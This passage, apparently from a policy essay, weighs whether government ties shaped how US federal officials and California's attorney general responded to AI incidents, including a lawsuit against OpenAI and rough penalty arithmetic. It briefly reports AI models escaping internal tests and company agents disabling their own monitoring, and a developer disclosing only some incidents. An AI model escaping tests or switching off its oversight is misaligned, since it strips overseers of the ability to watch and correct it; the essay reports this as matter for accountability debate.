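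OpenAI accepted the White House's request, while Anthropic refused to withdraw Fable 5. Officials approached OpenAI before its release, when a delay was relatively easy, but approached Anthropic after it had released its model. Officials restricted GPT-5.6 within two weeks of restricting Fable 5, which is hard to explain if they only wanted to punish Anthropic.

The break-in is easier to compare with other companies' models escaping from tests than with the Fable flaw, because it happened in an internal test and export controls were not an obvious remedy. Anthropic and Meta both reported similar incidents that summer, according to the Washington Examiner, and the federal government does not appear to have penalised them either. Those incidents may have been less serious, but the lack of penalties suggests that federal officials lacked a suitable law or were unwilling to act against any developer.

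Even a clean comparison of two companies would prove little. Suppose that state ties made no difference, and chance decided which company got the harsher treatment. The one with weaker ties would still have got it half the time. Someone who gave favouritism even odds beforehand, and thought it would always produce this result, should raise their estimate only to

0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.67.

The estimate should be lower than that because of the differences in conduct, products and politics. It is also unclear whether OpenAI's ties to public computing were much stronger. The president endorsed Stargate, but in October the two companies pledged similar amounts to the Genesis Mission. If officials favoured OpenAI, Altman's good relations with the president are a more likely reason than its data centres.

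### Why states went to court

As a state attorney general, Bonta did not need OpenAI's computing power for a national programme and was never going to hold its shares, so he could sue without damaging a project his own office had promoted. The FBI and the EPA were in a similar position in 1989, when they searched a nuclear weapons plant that the Energy Department depended on.

That independence does not prove that federal ties prevented federal action. States often enforce consumer-protection laws against large companies, and a claim that OpenAI misled the public fits those laws. Party politics may have played a part, since Bonta is a Democrat and Trump a Republican, though Republican-led Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI. Like the federal government, California has a financial interest in OpenAI through tax, since the company is based in San Francisco. Bonta's decision to sue is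 modest evidence that a financial interest need not stop an independent prosecutor.

Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI replied that California had singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. OpenAI has a point about the escapes, but the charge that it disclosed only 27 incidents concerns its own conduct.

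The suit might also lead developers to publish less, because Bonta uses OpenAI's own published reports as evidence, including one in which OpenAI admitted that agents inside the company had been able to disable their monitoring. But voluntary disclosure isn't worth much if companies can publish only a third of their incidents without penalty. A law requiring all developers to report would reduce the problem, because honesty would no longer put a company at a disadvantage.

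California is asking for $2,500 from each of two defendants for every proven violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

which OpenAI would hardly notice. If it counted a million misled users instead, the total would be $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than the money, and it would apply whether or not the company had accepted public support. But lawsuits are slow. California sued four months after the break-in, while Lutnick acted three days after Fable's release. A judge would also need technical help to check whether OpenAI was obeying the order. California has no equivalent of CAISI, so it might have to rely on outside experts such as METR, with the court guaranteeing them better access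 than OpenAI offered in August.
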